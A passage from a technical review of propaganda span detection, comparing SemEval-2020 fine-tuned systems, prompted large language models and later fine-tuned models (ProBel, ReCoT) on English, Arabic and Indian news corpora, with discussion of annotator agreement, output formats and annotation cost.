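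Jurkiewicz, Borchmann and colleagues (2020), in *ApplicaAI at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, also used RoBERTa with a CRF, but enlarged the training data by self-training:

1. Train the model on the gold labels.
2. Have it mark 500,000 random sentences from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.
3. Train a new model on the gold labels and the machine-made labels together.
4. Repeat twice, each time with the best model so far and new sentences.

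F1 on the development articles rose from 0.509 to 0.522. Jurkiewicz and colleagues later trained each version ten times with different random seeds to check how much of this was luck. Average F1 was 0.452 for plain RoBERTa, 0.474 with a CRF, 0.491 with a CRF and one round of self-training, and 0.500 after three rounds. Self-training helped on average, but scores after three rounds still had a standard deviation of 0.018, about the same as the gap between first and second place in the competition. The gap between second and third was only 0.003, so the order of the leading teams is weak evidence of which design is best.

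*Hitachi at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Morio, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest system, which used six fine-tuned language models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The models also received each word's part of speech and whether the word belonged to a name. Each model learned to find spans, name techniques and judge whether a sentence contained any propaganda. If the sentence score fell below a threshold, the system marked nothing in that sentence, much like the 2019 gate.

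To combine the models, the team divided the training articles into five parts. They trained each of the six language models with three settings, five times per setting, each time leaving out a different part for testing. This made 90 trained models. A linear classifier then learned from the test outputs how much weight to give each setting. On the development articles, the full combination had an F1 of 0.494, barely higher than the 0.493 from a combination of RoBERTa models alone.

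High scores on the development articles could also be misleading, because teams could submit unlimited attempts on those articles. The team syrapropa ranked first on them with an F1 of 0.53, but 25th on the test articles with 0.37. Li and Xiao (2020), in *syrapropa at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning their models had adapted too closely to the articles they were tuned on.

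### Which techniques the systems found

Jurkiewicz and colleagues broke down their system's misses by technique. On the development articles, the system fully marked 23% of gold spans, partly marked 43%, and missed 33% entirely. For each technique, the table below shows the share of gold spans it missed entirely and its corrected F1 for naming the technique on the test articles. The counts and average lengths are from the 2019 corpus.

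| Technique | Labels | Average length (characters) | Missed completely | F1 (naming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 2,547 | 24 | 29% | 0.78 |
| Name calling or labelling | 1,294 | 26 | 33% | 0.76 |
| Repetition | 767 | 17 | 40% | 0.59 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 571 | 45 | 39% | 0.37 |
| Doubt (questioning someone's credibility) | 562 | 123 | 51% | 0.56 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 367 | 94 | 25% | 0.47 |
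| Flag-waving (appeal to national or group feeling) | 330 | 62 | 9% | 0.70 |
| Causal oversimplification (one cause given where there are several) | 233 | 121 | 44% | 0.23 |
| Slogans | 172 | 25 | 30% | 0.59 |
| Appeal to authority | 169 | 131 | 35% | 0.48 |
| Whataboutism, straw man, red herring (ways of avoiding the actual argument) | 139 | 97 | 48% | 0.28 |
| Black-and-white fallacy (only two options offered) | 134 | 98 | 45% | 0.51 |
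| Thought-terminating cliché ("it is what it is") | 95 | 35 | 35% | 0.39 |
| Bandwagon, reductio ad Hitlerum (judging an idea by who supports it) | 83 | 96 | 80% | 0.08 |

Some of the percentages rest on few cases. The 80% in the last row is four spans out of five.

Loaded language and name calling make up just over half of all labels, and the system scored highest at naming them. Across the fourteen classes, the rank correlation between the number of labels and the naming score is about 0.6 (1 would mean identical rankings). Li and Xiao provide more direct evidence that scarcity matters. They trained a version of BERT with a heavier penalty for errors on rarer techniques. F1 on the rarest classes rose by more than 0.20, though the overall score fell from 0.58 to 0.56.

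But frequency can't explain why exaggeration, with 571 labels, scored 0.37 while flag-waving, with 330, scored 0.70. *Fine-Tuned Neural Models for Propaganda Detection at the Sentence and Fragment Levels* (Alhindi, Pfeiffer and Muresan, 2019) points to typical wording, such as "American people" in flag-waving. The paper's detector in the first competition relied heavily on such cues, including dictionary tags like "vulgar" and "ethnic slur". It had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.08. For nine of the eighteen techniques, it made no correct detections in either the development or the test articles.

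Shorter spans also tend to go with higher naming scores, though this correlation is a little weaker, at about 0.5. Loaded language is often a single striking word. Chernyavskiy and colleagues note that many words in a long span are not propagandistic by themselves, so a detector that judges word by word easily marks only part of the span. ApplicaAI's system found some part of the span for 64% of the appeals to authority, but the whole span for only 7%.

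Doubt shows how much finding a span can differ from naming its technique. The system missed half of the Doubt spans, yet it scored an F1 of 0.56 at naming them when the organisers supplied the boundaries. Doubt can take almost any wording, and the example Alhindi and colleagues give, "I've seen little that has changed", would be unremarkable in most articles. When the propaganda span is already marked, however, a system only has to choose among fourteen labels, and the span's length or a question word at its start can help.

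A phrase such as "the caravan" looks harmless in a single sentence, and readers notice the repetition technique only when the phrase keeps coming back. RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens at once, while the average article in the 2020 corpus has 875, so Chernyavskiy and colleagues added a rule outside the model. If a span matched at least two other spans in the article, ignoring word endings and common words, they labelled it repetition. If it matched only one, they used the label only when the classifier gave repetition at least a tiny probability. If it matched none, they almost ruled the label out.

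This rule raised the overall naming score on the development articles from 0.629 to 0.664, more than any other step. But it compared each span with the other gold spans, which the organisers had supplied. A detector working on a new article would have to find the spans itself, so the rule would probably help it less.

Nearby sentences do not seem to give a detector enough context to recognise propaganda. BERT did no better when Alhindi and colleagues also gave it the sentences before and after the one it was judging. Some of the necessary information isn't in the article. A reader has to know what the opponent said to recognise a straw man, and has to know the other causes to recognise an oversimplified cause. Many of the techniques that require such knowledge are also rare and take up long passages, so we can't tell from this corpus how much better detectors would do at them with more examples.

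### Does disagreement set a ceiling?

When two trained people marking the same article agree at a gamma of only 0.3, the gold labels depend partly on who did the marking. Even a perfect reader would lose points where the annotators made mistakes, which limits the F1 a detector can reach. The gamma of 0.3 doesn't set that limit, because gamma and F1 are different measures.

The counts from the two-stage procedure allow a rough estimate of how well one annotator would score. Suppose that every gold label came from at least one of the two annotators, and that the discussion kept every phrase that both had marked. Then 5,921 gold labels had one finder and the other 1,564 had two. For the average annotator,

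recall = (5,921/2 + 1,564) / 7,485 = 0.60

precision = (5,921/2 + 1,564) / (11,122/2 + 1,564) = 0.64

which gives an F1 of 0.62. This is generous to the annotators, because they took part in the final decision and the estimate ignores errors at the boundaries. Hitachi's 0.52 comes from other articles and a different scoring rule, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. They do suggest that the best detector of 2020 was not hopelessly far behind one professional working alone.

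A model can also score higher than a single annotator. A person who overlooks a phrase in one article may mark a similar phrase in the next, so a model trained on hundreds of articles can learn the pattern without repeating each omission. More careful annotation can also raise the limit on a model's score by correcting the labels used for scoring.

The 2020 test articles offer some evidence for this. At least three experts who had not done the original annotation reviewed them. These articles have about 4.4 labels per 1,000 characters, compared with 2.9 in the training articles, so the extra review probably added phrases that the first annotators had missed. Hitachi's precision was 0.42 on the development articles, which had no extra review, and 0.56 on the test articles, while its recall fell from 0.62 to 0.48. We would expect this pattern if some of its apparent false alarms were propaganda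 that the annotators had missed. But the articles also differ, so the extra review may not explain the whole change.

Better annotation cannot remove disagreements in which both annotators have noticed a phrase but judge it differently. One reply to the ceiling argument is that these disagreements are informative. Early crowdsourcing trials suggested that people seldom see propaganda in a text they agree with. If so, a split between annotators may show that a phrase reads as neutral to one audience and loaded to another. This information is lost with a single gold label, because "Congressweasels", which almost anyone would call an insult, gets the same kind of label as a phrase that one annotator accepted only after a long argument. A detector could instead predict the share of readers who would mark each phrase.

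This corpus is poorly suited to training such a detector. Only two people marked each article in the first stage, so the share of annotators who marked a phrase could only be none, half or all. They were also told to suppress the reactions that would differ between audiences. When only one of them marked a phrase, the other may have been tired and missed it. To tell disagreement from oversight, researchers would need many more annotators with different political views, and would have to ask each of them about the phrases they had left unmarked.

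## Large language models asked to mark the words themselves

A general-purpose language model can look for propaganda by following written instructions, without training on thousands of hand-marked phrases. In 2024 researchers began testing how well this works. *Large Language Models for Propaganda Span Annotation* (Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on Arabic news, both as a detector given only the text and as an annotator also given people's marks. GPT-4's labels matched the experts' more closely when the prompt included the human marks and asked it to choose the final labels. Some of that gain is to be expected, since the experts had worked from the same marks. In a companion paper, *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?* (2024), GPT-4 did worse as the task moved from judging a whole paragraph to naming techniques and locating them.

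### Six models on the propaganda corpus

Kasner and colleagues tested six models on 100 English articles from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. Three were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The zero-shot prompt included a short definition of each of the eighteen techniques.

The table shows overlap-adjusted F1 for finding spans, and again when the technique also had to match. Gamma takes techniques into account.

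| Model | Marks per article | Average length (characters) | F1 (finding) | F1 (finding and naming) | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 18.5 | 54 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.0 | 59 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 3.7 | 65 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7 | 92 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (reasoning) | 4.5 | 89 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
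| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 91 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Gold labels | 14.2 | 40 | | | |

The plain BERT detector of 2019, trained on this corpus, had an F1 of 0.38 for finding the words and 0.21 when it also had to name the technique. Gemini came close only on the first score. All six prompted models lost at least 60% of their F1 when the technique had to match, while BERT lost about 45%. BERT had seen thousands of examples of how these annotators used each label, whereas the prompted models had only the definitions. Kasner and colleagues found that the models tended to confuse related categories and used fewer of them than the annotators did.

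The models also differed in how much they marked. GPT-4o made about one mark for every six gold labels, so its recall for finding them was only 0.12. Gemini marked more than the annotators had, with a recall of 0.48 and a precision of 0.27. o3-mini had the highest precision, 0.41, but its recall was 0.18.

All six models marked longer stretches than the annotators, which lowers their precision under this scoring rule. A 92-character mark that contains a 40-character gold span scores at most 40/92, or 0.43, even though it covers the whole span. The annotators were told to mark as little text as possible, but the models' prompt did not include a length instruction. Adding one might have raised the models' scores.

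The models score below people on every comparison, but the size of the gap depends on which human figure we use, and none of the comparisons is quite fair. Kasner and colleagues use the gamma of 0.31 between professional annotators in the corpus's pilot. They give Claude's 0.16 as the best model score, although their full results list 0.20 for Gemini. The gap is smaller against the pairs who went on to annotate the corpus. These human figures measure agreement between two people, whereas the models' scores measure agreement with the gold labels. Every annotator scored at least 0.39 against the gold labels, but they had an advantage because they had helped to decide those labels.

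The models may also have had an advantage because the corpus has been public since 2019, so the articles, and even the labels, could have been in their training data. Kasner and colleagues worried about this kind of contamination and built a new dataset for another of their tasks, in which annotators looked for errors in short texts that language models had written from weather, football and smartphone data. On that task the best models roughly matched the agreement between crowdworkers, with o3-mini reaching the highest gamma, 0.27. Annotators can settle many of those cases by checking the text against the data, but they can't do this for loaded language.

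### Who is wrong when the model and the gold labels disagree?

A low F1 can come from bad marks or from bad gold labels. To find out more, seven of the researchers reviewed 216 of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them. Half of the marks were for propaganda and half for errors in the texts written from data. The reviewers judged 107 of them correct, just under 50%. The 108 propaganda marks divided as follows:

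- 55 correct
- 6 partly correct
- 14 with the wrong technique
- 31 incorrect
- 2 impossible to decide

Some of the mistakes were crude. The models sometimes marked leftover web markup or off-topic text as propaganda, for instance.

Even so, a 51% success rate is much higher than the six models' average precision against the gold labels, which was only 0.10 when the technique had to match. Part of the difference comes from the sample, which took one mark per technique from each model, so rare techniques counted as much as common ones. The reviewers may also have been lenient, because accepting a phrase that comes with a plausible reason is easier than picking it out of an article unaided.

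The rest of the difference probably comes from the gold labels. Across both tasks, the marks that reviewers judged correct overlapped with the human annotations by only 24% when the category had to match, and by 51% when it did not. Missing labels lower the measured precision, as they did with the Wikipedia edits. Here they would lower it to roughly 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, which is close to the measured 0.10, although the 24% is not specific to propaganda.

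When the corpus's annotators met to discuss phrases that only one of them had marked, they kept 53%. The reviewers accepted nearly the same share of the models' marks. The judges and procedures differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but a model's mark seems about as likely to survive review as one made by a single professional annotator.

Kasner and colleagues then reviewed 108 marks by crowdworkers on the data-based texts and judged 49 of them correct, or 45%, compared with 52 of 108 for the models on the same task. The crowdworkers were among the 50 people, out of 230, who had passed a qualifying test. Nobody in this experiment reviewed the gold labels for propaganda, so their error rate is unknown. It is probably lower, because the labels came from trained professionals and went through discussion. The gold labels may still omit many valid phrases, as the extra labels in the 2020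 test articles also suggest.

Errors in the gold labels can also change the ranking of the models. Gemini had the highest F1 for propaganda, but the reviewers accepted only 7 of its 18 sampled marks, compared with 15 of 18 for o3-mini. The samples are small, and the review didn't count the words a model missed, which favors o3-mini because it makes far fewer marks. Someone who wants a short list of reliable marks might still prefer o3-mini, although its F1 is a third lower than Gemini's.

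### What prompting methods change

Jose and Greenstadt (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, compared five ways of prompting GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all in versions from early 2024. They used the same corpus but only six techniques, and asked about one technique at a time:

- Zero-shot prompting gives the definition and asks for the phrases.
- One-shot prompting adds an annotated article.
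- Chain-of-thought prompting tells the model to go through the text phrase by phrase and reason about each one before it answers.
- Generated knowledge prompting has the model explain the technique, and why a phrase fits it, before it lists the phrases.
- Self-consistency prompting collects several answers and keeps what most of them agree on.

The scores below are averages of the F1 for each technique.

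| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| One-shot | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Chain of thought | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Generated knowledge | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Self-consistency | 0.12 | 0.16 | not tested |

The best method improved on zero-shot prompting by only 0.02 or 0.03. Jose and Greenstadt tried several wordings for most methods and reported the best one, so some of that gain may be luck.

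They conclude that the models do far worse than ApplicaAI's trained system from the 2020 competition, for which they give an F1 of 0.67. That comparison is probably unfair, because 0.67 looks like a score for naming the technique when the organisers had already supplied the exact phrase. ApplicaAI's F1 for finding spans was only 0.50. A fairer comparison is with the 2019 model that first classifies the whole sentence, because it also had to find the phrases itself. It averaged 0.14 on these six techniques, about the same as GPT-4. GPT-4 did much better than that model at name calling (up to 0.31, against 0) and much worse at loaded language (at most 0.24, against 0.40).

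GPT-4 marked far too much text. With zero-shot prompting, its recall for exaggeration or minimisation was 0.53 but its precision was 0.04, so only about one mark in 23 matched a gold label. The pattern was the same for doubt and appeal to fear. Jose and Greenstadt suggest that some of these false alarms may be phrases the annotators missed, and Kasner and colleagues' review makes that plausible. But missing labels can hardly explain so many false alarms.

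The form of the prompt may explain more. Asking for examples of exaggeration implies that the article contains some. GPT-4o, which had to look for all eighteen techniques in one pass, marked very little. This is only a guess, because the two models and prompts also differ in other ways, but a detector's developer could easily test it.

Asking a model to reason can make it worse at marking errors. Kasner and colleagues tested variations of their prompt on 84 of the data-based texts, and asking Llama 3.3 to think step by step cut its F1 from 0.20 to 0.09. The model marked only a third as many spans, because it tended to drop a real error once it had written down an argument against marking it. DeepSeek-R1, which is built on Llama and trained to reason, hardly changed. Reasoning models were generally better than ordinary ones on these texts, but on propaganda DeepSeek-R1 and Llama had almost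 the same F1 and gamma.

Examples had mixed effects too. Adding five annotated texts raised Llama's F1 from 0.20 to 0.25 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.21. Detailed guidelines helped both models: without them, Llama's F1 fell to 0.11 and DeepSeek-R1's to 0.20. The guidelines covered awkward cases, such as whether a rounded temperature counts as an error, and included an instruction to skip uncertain cases. The propaganda prompt had no such advice, although professional annotators needed a flowchart and a lot of discussion to apply the same definitions. The low scores for propaganda are therefore partly due to sparse instructions.

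### Getting the exact words back

A model may recognise a loaded phrase but fail to report where it is. Semin and colleagues recount that Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam first asked for the start and end position of each propaganda span, found the numbers inaccurate, and matched quoted text instead.

Language models can get character positions wrong because they process text as tokens and have no direct access to the characters inside them. In an example from Semin and colleagues, a model looking for translation errors in a Czech sentence returned positions 247 to 261. The marked text began two letters into the word "letadla" (aircraft) and ended one letter into "letět" (to fly). When the researchers printed a position number before each word, the model marked whole words.

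Their tests included GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from August 2025. The table gives its scores, from 0 to 100, on all four tasks. The last task is the artificial test full of repetitions.

| Output format | Names | Grammar errors | Translation errors | Repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the text with tags around the spans | 74.3 | 37.4 | 12.2 | 73.0 |
| Character positions | 38.3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 48.8 |
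| Character positions, with numbers printed in the text | 78.9 | 27.1 | 11.3 | 83.2 |
| Quoted phrases | 79.0 | 22.4 | 12.1 | 48.4 |
| Quoted phrases with an occurrence number | 79.5 | 26.7 | 12.3 | 76.4 |

The occurrence number made a large difference for repeated patterns and almost none for names, which rarely repeat in a short text. In propaganda, it should matter most for the repetition technique, where an article may repeat the same slogan many times.

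Tags mark each span where it occurs, so repeated phrases cause less trouble, but any change the model makes while copying the text shifts all later positions. Semin and colleagues' software therefore treats a tag's position as an estimate. If the original text there does not match the tagged words, the software searches for the nearest match.

Restricting a model's quotations to text that appears in the input helps only in some cases. It raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 12.1 to 17.4 on grammar errors, where the input had unusual spacing that the model kept correcting. It did not improve the model's scores on names or translation errors. The method also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. OpenAI doesn't provide these for GPT-5-mini, so only someone running an open model can use the method.

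Reasoning can partly make up for a poor format. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's score for marking names by plain character positions rose from 19.1 to 69.8, because it sometimes counted the characters one by one. Occasionally it counted for so long that it reached the output limit before answering.

Finding translation errors is probably the closest of these four tasks to finding propaganda, because in both, competent people often disagree about what to mark. GPT-5-mini scored between 8 and 12 on it in every format in the table. Google's Gemma 4 had the best score of any model, 14.2 with tags, but it scored 88.9 on names in the same format. A better format can correct spans that the model has identified but reported badly, but it does little when the model and the annotators disagree about which words to mark.

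The propaganda tests used models from early 2025 or before. Current models are much stronger and may well score higher, but in the 2026 tests on cognitive bias triggers, even the best model was far behind human annotators at locating the wording. Newer GPT and open models also had high recall and low precision on the propaganda corpus.

### Cost, and people who correct the model's marks

Language models are far cheaper than people. Kasner and colleagues estimate that marking 1,000 of the data-based texts would cost about $500 with crowdworkers, $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 with o3-mini. Claude and o3-mini were also faster, taking 9 and 22 seconds per text, compared with 129 for the crowdworkers. DeepSeek-R1, which ran on the researchers' own computers, was slower than the crowdworkers at 228 seconds.

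These texts averaged only 118 words. Professional annotators spent about 53 minutes on each of the much longer articles in the propaganda corpus, so the possible savings are larger for propaganda. But the prices cover only producing the marks, and someone still has to find the ones that are wrong.

Kasner and colleagues therefore suggest that a model should mark the text first and people should correct its marks, which is called pre-annotation. In 2025 experiments with social media posts, pre-annotation reduced annotators' working time and increased their agreement. These annotators saw the phrases a model had extracted, each with a label, and chose one propaganda label for the whole post. They did not have to search for phrases the model had missed.

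Pre-annotation is most likely to fail at that search. Gemini, the most thorough of the six models, covered about half of the gold-labelled text in the propaganda articles. An annotator who only accepted or rejected its marks would never consider the other half. An annotator working from GPT-4o's marks would miss nearly nine-tenths. The model should therefore mark too much rather than too little, because a person can delete a bad suggestion in seconds but has to reread the article to find an omission.

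Higher agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because two people who start from the same suggestions will agree more often even if the suggestions are poor. Both may accept a doubtful phrase that neither would have marked alone. Researchers can check for this by having other annotators mark a sample of the texts without suggestions and comparing the two sets of labels.

Models can also fill gaps in existing data. *Fine-grained and Dense Annotation of Czech Propaganda Using Large Language Models* (Sabol and Horák) starts from a collection of Czech news articles in which annotators had mostly recorded only whether a technique occurred somewhere in the article. They had marked supporting phrases in about 35% of the documents, and only sparsely in those. With such data, a person has already named the technique, so the model only has to find the words. This avoids the step at which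 the six models lost most of their score, but a person still has to check the phrases the model picks before they can serve as gold labels.

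## Models trained on labelled phrases in Arabic, English and Indian news

Fine-tuning a language model on hand-marked phrases combines the two methods described so far. The model already has broad knowledge of language, and training teaches it how annotators use each label. Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *ProBel*, tried this on Arabic and English. Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026), in *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, worked with English-language news from India and had a model write out its reasoning before marking any phrases.

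### Four questions about each text

ProBel is a dataset of 47,734 short texts. The 21,097 Arabic items are news paragraphs and about 5,700 tweets about the Israeli-Palestinian war. The 26,637 English items are sentences from 347 news articles on topics of late 2023 and early 2024. The labels on each item answer four questions:

- Does it contain propaganda?
- Which of 23 techniques does it use? (The techniques fall into six broader categories.)
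- Where are the phrases that use them?
- Why do those phrases count as propaganda?

The first two answers follow from the third. An item counts as propaganda if it contains at least one marked span, and its techniques are the ones assigned to its spans.

At least two people marked each text independently, and experts then settled the differences. Agreement (gamma) between the individual annotators and the final labels averaged 0.55 for Arabic and 0.54 for English. As in the 2019 corpus, these figures overstate agreement because the annotators' own marks went into the final labels. Agreement also varied widely between annotators. *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?* (Hasanain, Ahmed and Alam, 2024), which produced part of the Arabic data, reports values from 0.26 to 0.71 for its seven annotators.

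OpenAI's o1 model wrote the explanations that answer the fourth question. Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *PropXplain*, the smaller dataset that ProBel extends. They gave o1 the gold label and asked it to explain why the label was right. Raters gave the resulting explanations average scores of 4.3 to 4.8 out of 5 on qualities such as clarity and plausibility. But a fluent model can write a plausible defence of a wrong label, so these ratings are weak evidence that the labels are correct.

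### Scores fall as the question gets finer

Kmainasi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on all the tasks in both languages. The table compares it with two commercial models that received only instructions and could reason before answering. The "simple baseline" answers the yes/no question by coin flip, assigns the most common label for categories and techniques, and marks the whole text for spans.

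| Question | Simple baseline | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: propaganda or not | 0.470 | 0.657 | 0.673 | 0.735 |
| English: category | 0.196 | 0.356 | 0.364 | 0.410 |
| English: technique | 0.162 | 0.252 | 0.282 | 0.272 |
| English: spans with technique | 0.038 | 0.180 | 0.213 | 0.241 |
| Arabic: propaganda or not | 0.499 | 0.646 | 0.505 | 0.763 |
| Arabic: category | 0.558 | 0.467 | 0.305 | 0.682 |
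| Arabic: technique | 0.466 | 0.358 | 0.218 | 0.575 |
| Arabic: spans with technique | 0.082 | 0.218 | 0.148 | 0.411 |

Versions of Qwen trained only to mark spans, and in only one language, did slightly better at marking them, scoring 0.255 in English and 0.421 in Arabic, the best span scores in the study. GPT-4 had scored 0.118 on the Arabic task without being trained for it.

All the figures are F1 scores, but calculated in three different ways. The yes/no score averages the F1 for "propaganda" and the F1 for "not propaganda", so guessing scores almost 0.5. The category and technique scores pool all labels, and the span score is adjusted for overlap. Part of the drop from 0.735 to 0.255 therefore comes from the change in scoring method. Comparing each score with the simple baseline corrects for some of this. In English, the fine-tuned models close half the gap between the baseline and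 a perfect score on the yes/no question, but less than a quarter of it on spans. Finding spans is therefore harder, though the raw scores exaggerate the difference.

The lead over the commercial models is uncertain because prompted scores depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen without any training scored 0.683 on the English yes/no question, higher than GPT-5 or Gemini, but only 0.439 on the Arabic one. When Kmainasi and colleagues asked it all the questions in one prompt and let it reason first, its Arabic score rose to 0.642 and its English score fell to 0.598. Both commercial models also have successors, which may do better.

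A bigger model doesn't help much with English spans either. BERT, trained on the same data to label each token, scored 0.227, ahead of GPT-5 and only 0.03 behind the best Qwen. The gap was much larger in Arabic, where an Arabic version of BERT scored 0.249. A large model can also do better with a classification layer than with written answers. A Llama model of about Qwen's size scored 0.392 this way at naming English techniques, compared with Qwen's 0.272.

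### Why the Arabic score is higher

The three most common techniques cover 94.8% of the propaganda items in Arabic and 67.0% in English, so the detector's higher score in Arabic (0.421, compared with 0.255 in English) doesn't show that it is better at recognizing Arabic propaganda. Loaded language appears in 675 of the 1,326 Arabic test items. A program that always answers "loaded language" scores 0.466 at naming Arabic techniques, higher than GPT-5, Gemini and every other prompted model in the study.

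The skew affects the span score too, because that score pools the spans of all techniques. In the 8,000 Arabic paragraphs that Hasanain, Ahmed and Alam annotated, about 59% of the marked spans are loaded language. A detector that marked exactly those spans and nothing else would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.74. A detector could therefore score 0.421 without recognising any of the other 22 techniques.

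The bilingual Qwen recognised few techniques well. Its F1 for recognising that an item contains loaded language was 0.80 in Arabic and 0.44 in English. Always guessing "yes" would give 0.67 in Arabic and 0.20 in English, where the technique is much rarer, so the English result is the larger improvement over guessing. For exaggeration in Arabic, which had 159 test items, its F1 was 0.27. The model scored zero on eleven of the fourteen Arabic techniques with fewer than 20 test items each, and on ten of eleven in English.

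### What carries over between tasks and languages

Kmainasi and colleagues also trained Qwen on one task or one language at a time and tested it on the others. The table's span scores use the output format that worked better in each language, which was tags around the phrases for Arabic and a list of quoted phrases for English.

| Training | Arabic yes/no | Arabic spans | English yes/no | English spans |
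|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.439 | 0.058 | 0.683 | 0.108 |
| Arabic, yes/no only | 0.754 | 0.177 | 0.638 | 0.106 |
| Arabic, spans only | 0.485 | 0.421 | 0.649 | 0.174 |
| Arabic, all tasks | 0.767 | 0.408 | 0.607 | 0.177 |
| English, yes/no only | 0.544 | 0.043 | 0.711 | 0.059 |
| English, spans only | 0.313 | 0.019 | 0.639 | 0.255 |
| English, all tasks | 0.400 | 0.004 | 0.712 | 0.203 |
| Both languages, all tasks | 0.763 | 0.411 | 0.735 | 0.241 |

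The model trained only on Arabic spans is the best at marking them, yet it does no better than chance when asked whether an Arabic text contains propaganda. This is odd, because a text that contains a span contains propaganda by definition. The model seems to have learned to mark spans without learning to use that ability to answer the yes/no question. Checking whether it marks any spans would probably work better than asking it that question. Training on yes/no answers raises the Arabic span score from 0.058 to 0.177, still far below the score from training on spans. Training on all tasks does little harm to performance on any of them.

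Transfer between the languages is uneven. English training lowers the model's score for marking Arabic spans from 0.058 to 0.004. Arabic training raises the score for English spans from 0.108 to 0.177, not far below the 0.203 from English training on the same tasks. But Arabic training also lowers the English yes/no score from 0.683 to 0.607.

The amount of propaganda in each half of the data may explain both effects. About 64% of the Arabic items are propaganda, with three spans each on average, compared with 28% and 1.5 spans in English. A model trained on English may learn to mark nothing in most items, and so miss most of the Arabic spans. A model trained on Arabic may mark too many spans in English that aren't propaganda. Researchers could test this by removing Arabic propaganda items until the two halves match.

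Joint training works well for this pair of languages but may not for others. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained whole-text hate speech detectors in 14 languages and found that similarity between languages best predicted transfer. Pooling all the data raised F1 for Spanish from 0.90 to 0.95 but lowered it for Persian from 0.80 to 0.64.

Even within English, more training data did not improve scores on every test set. When Kmainasi and colleagues expanded the English training set, a model trained only on the yes/no question improved from 0.582 to 0.711 on ProBel's test set but dropped from 0.641 to 0.593 on PropXplain's. The bilingual model trained on all tasks scored 0.685 on PropXplain's test set. All of the PropXplain scores may be too high, because Hasanain and colleagues split their data by sentence. All 250 articles supplied training sentences and 225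 also supplied test sentences, so the models had usually seen other parts of the article a test sentence came from.

### Reasoning before marking

In PropXplain, the fine-tuned model wrote its label before its explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the label. Afroz and colleagues reversed the order in ReCoT, a system that writes step-by-step reasoning about an article and then quotes the phrases. They consider the reasoning a partial cause of the decision. The order makes that possible but doesn't prove it, since a model can write reasoning that leads to an answer it would have given anyway. Altering the reasoning and checking whether the quoted phrases change would test this directly.

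ReCoT improves its reasoning in a loop:

1. Mistral Small 3.2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, receives a training article and the name of one technique. It writes its reasoning and quotes any phrases that use the technique.
2. Software scores the phrases against the gold labels.
3. The model tries the article again, this time with the reasoning from two other training articles in its prompt as examples.
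4. If the new phrases score higher, the new reasoning replaces the old. Otherwise the old version stays.
5. Steps 3 and 4 run through all the articles 25 times. Reasoning that has improved is more likely to serve as an example for other articles.

The model's weights never change. For each new article, its prompt contains one to five of the refined examples. The prompt also names the technique, so the model doesn't have to choose among the labels.

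One training article attacks a woman who chanted slogans against a citizenship law while others applauded health workers. The model had to look for a straw man, a distorted version of an opponent's position. At first it marked two long passages, and its F1 was 0.08. After 25 rounds it marked only the claim that she "riled against the people as the nation came together as one", and its F1 was 0.71.

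Scores on the training articles can only go up, because the loop discards every attempt that does worse. Some of the gain is therefore luck, so the scores that matter are those on new articles. The same selection affects the ratings of the reasoning. Eleven people read 20 samples from the start of the loop and 20 from the end, and the share they rated "good" for clarity rose from 15% to 67%. But the loop had already filtered the later samples using the gold labels, which can't be done for a new article.

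### The Indian news corpus and the results

The INDI-PROPspan corpus has 3,922 spans in 1,266 articles about the protests over India's Citizenship Amendment Act and the farmers' protests. The articles come from five outlets with different political leanings. Nine annotators marked 20 techniques, most of them from the 2019 list. The most common is smears, with 851 spans, followed by assertion, with 561. Assertion means stating a claim as fact without evidence, so annotators have to look for evidence as well as loaded words. Loaded language, which dominates the Arabic data, has only 342 spans.

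Pairs of annotators reached an average overlap F1 of 0.63, but on just 20 articles with 46 spans, so a few different marks could change the figure noticeably. Afroz and colleagues had deliberately included ambiguous cases. *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (Afroz, Vardhan and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier check that covered only which techniques an article contained. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.31, compared with 0.61 for whether the article favoured the government, the opposition or neither.

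The next table gives F1 averaged over techniques, so rare techniques count as much as common ones. Every entry except the 2020 Hitachi system uses Mistral. RePrompting and GEPA are other methods that improve prompts automatically. The "older corpus" is the Propaganda Techniques Corpus.

| System | Indian news, shared words | Indian news, overlap | Older corpus, shared words | Older corpus, overlap |
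|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.412 | 0.210 | 0.235 | 0.127 |
| ReCoT, three examples | 0.364 | 0.277 | 0.155 | 0.093 |
| RePrompting | 0.326 | 0.263 | 0.160 | 0.147 |
| GEPA | 0.296 | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.158 |
| One ordinary example | 0.318 | 0.244 | 0.200 | 0.159 |
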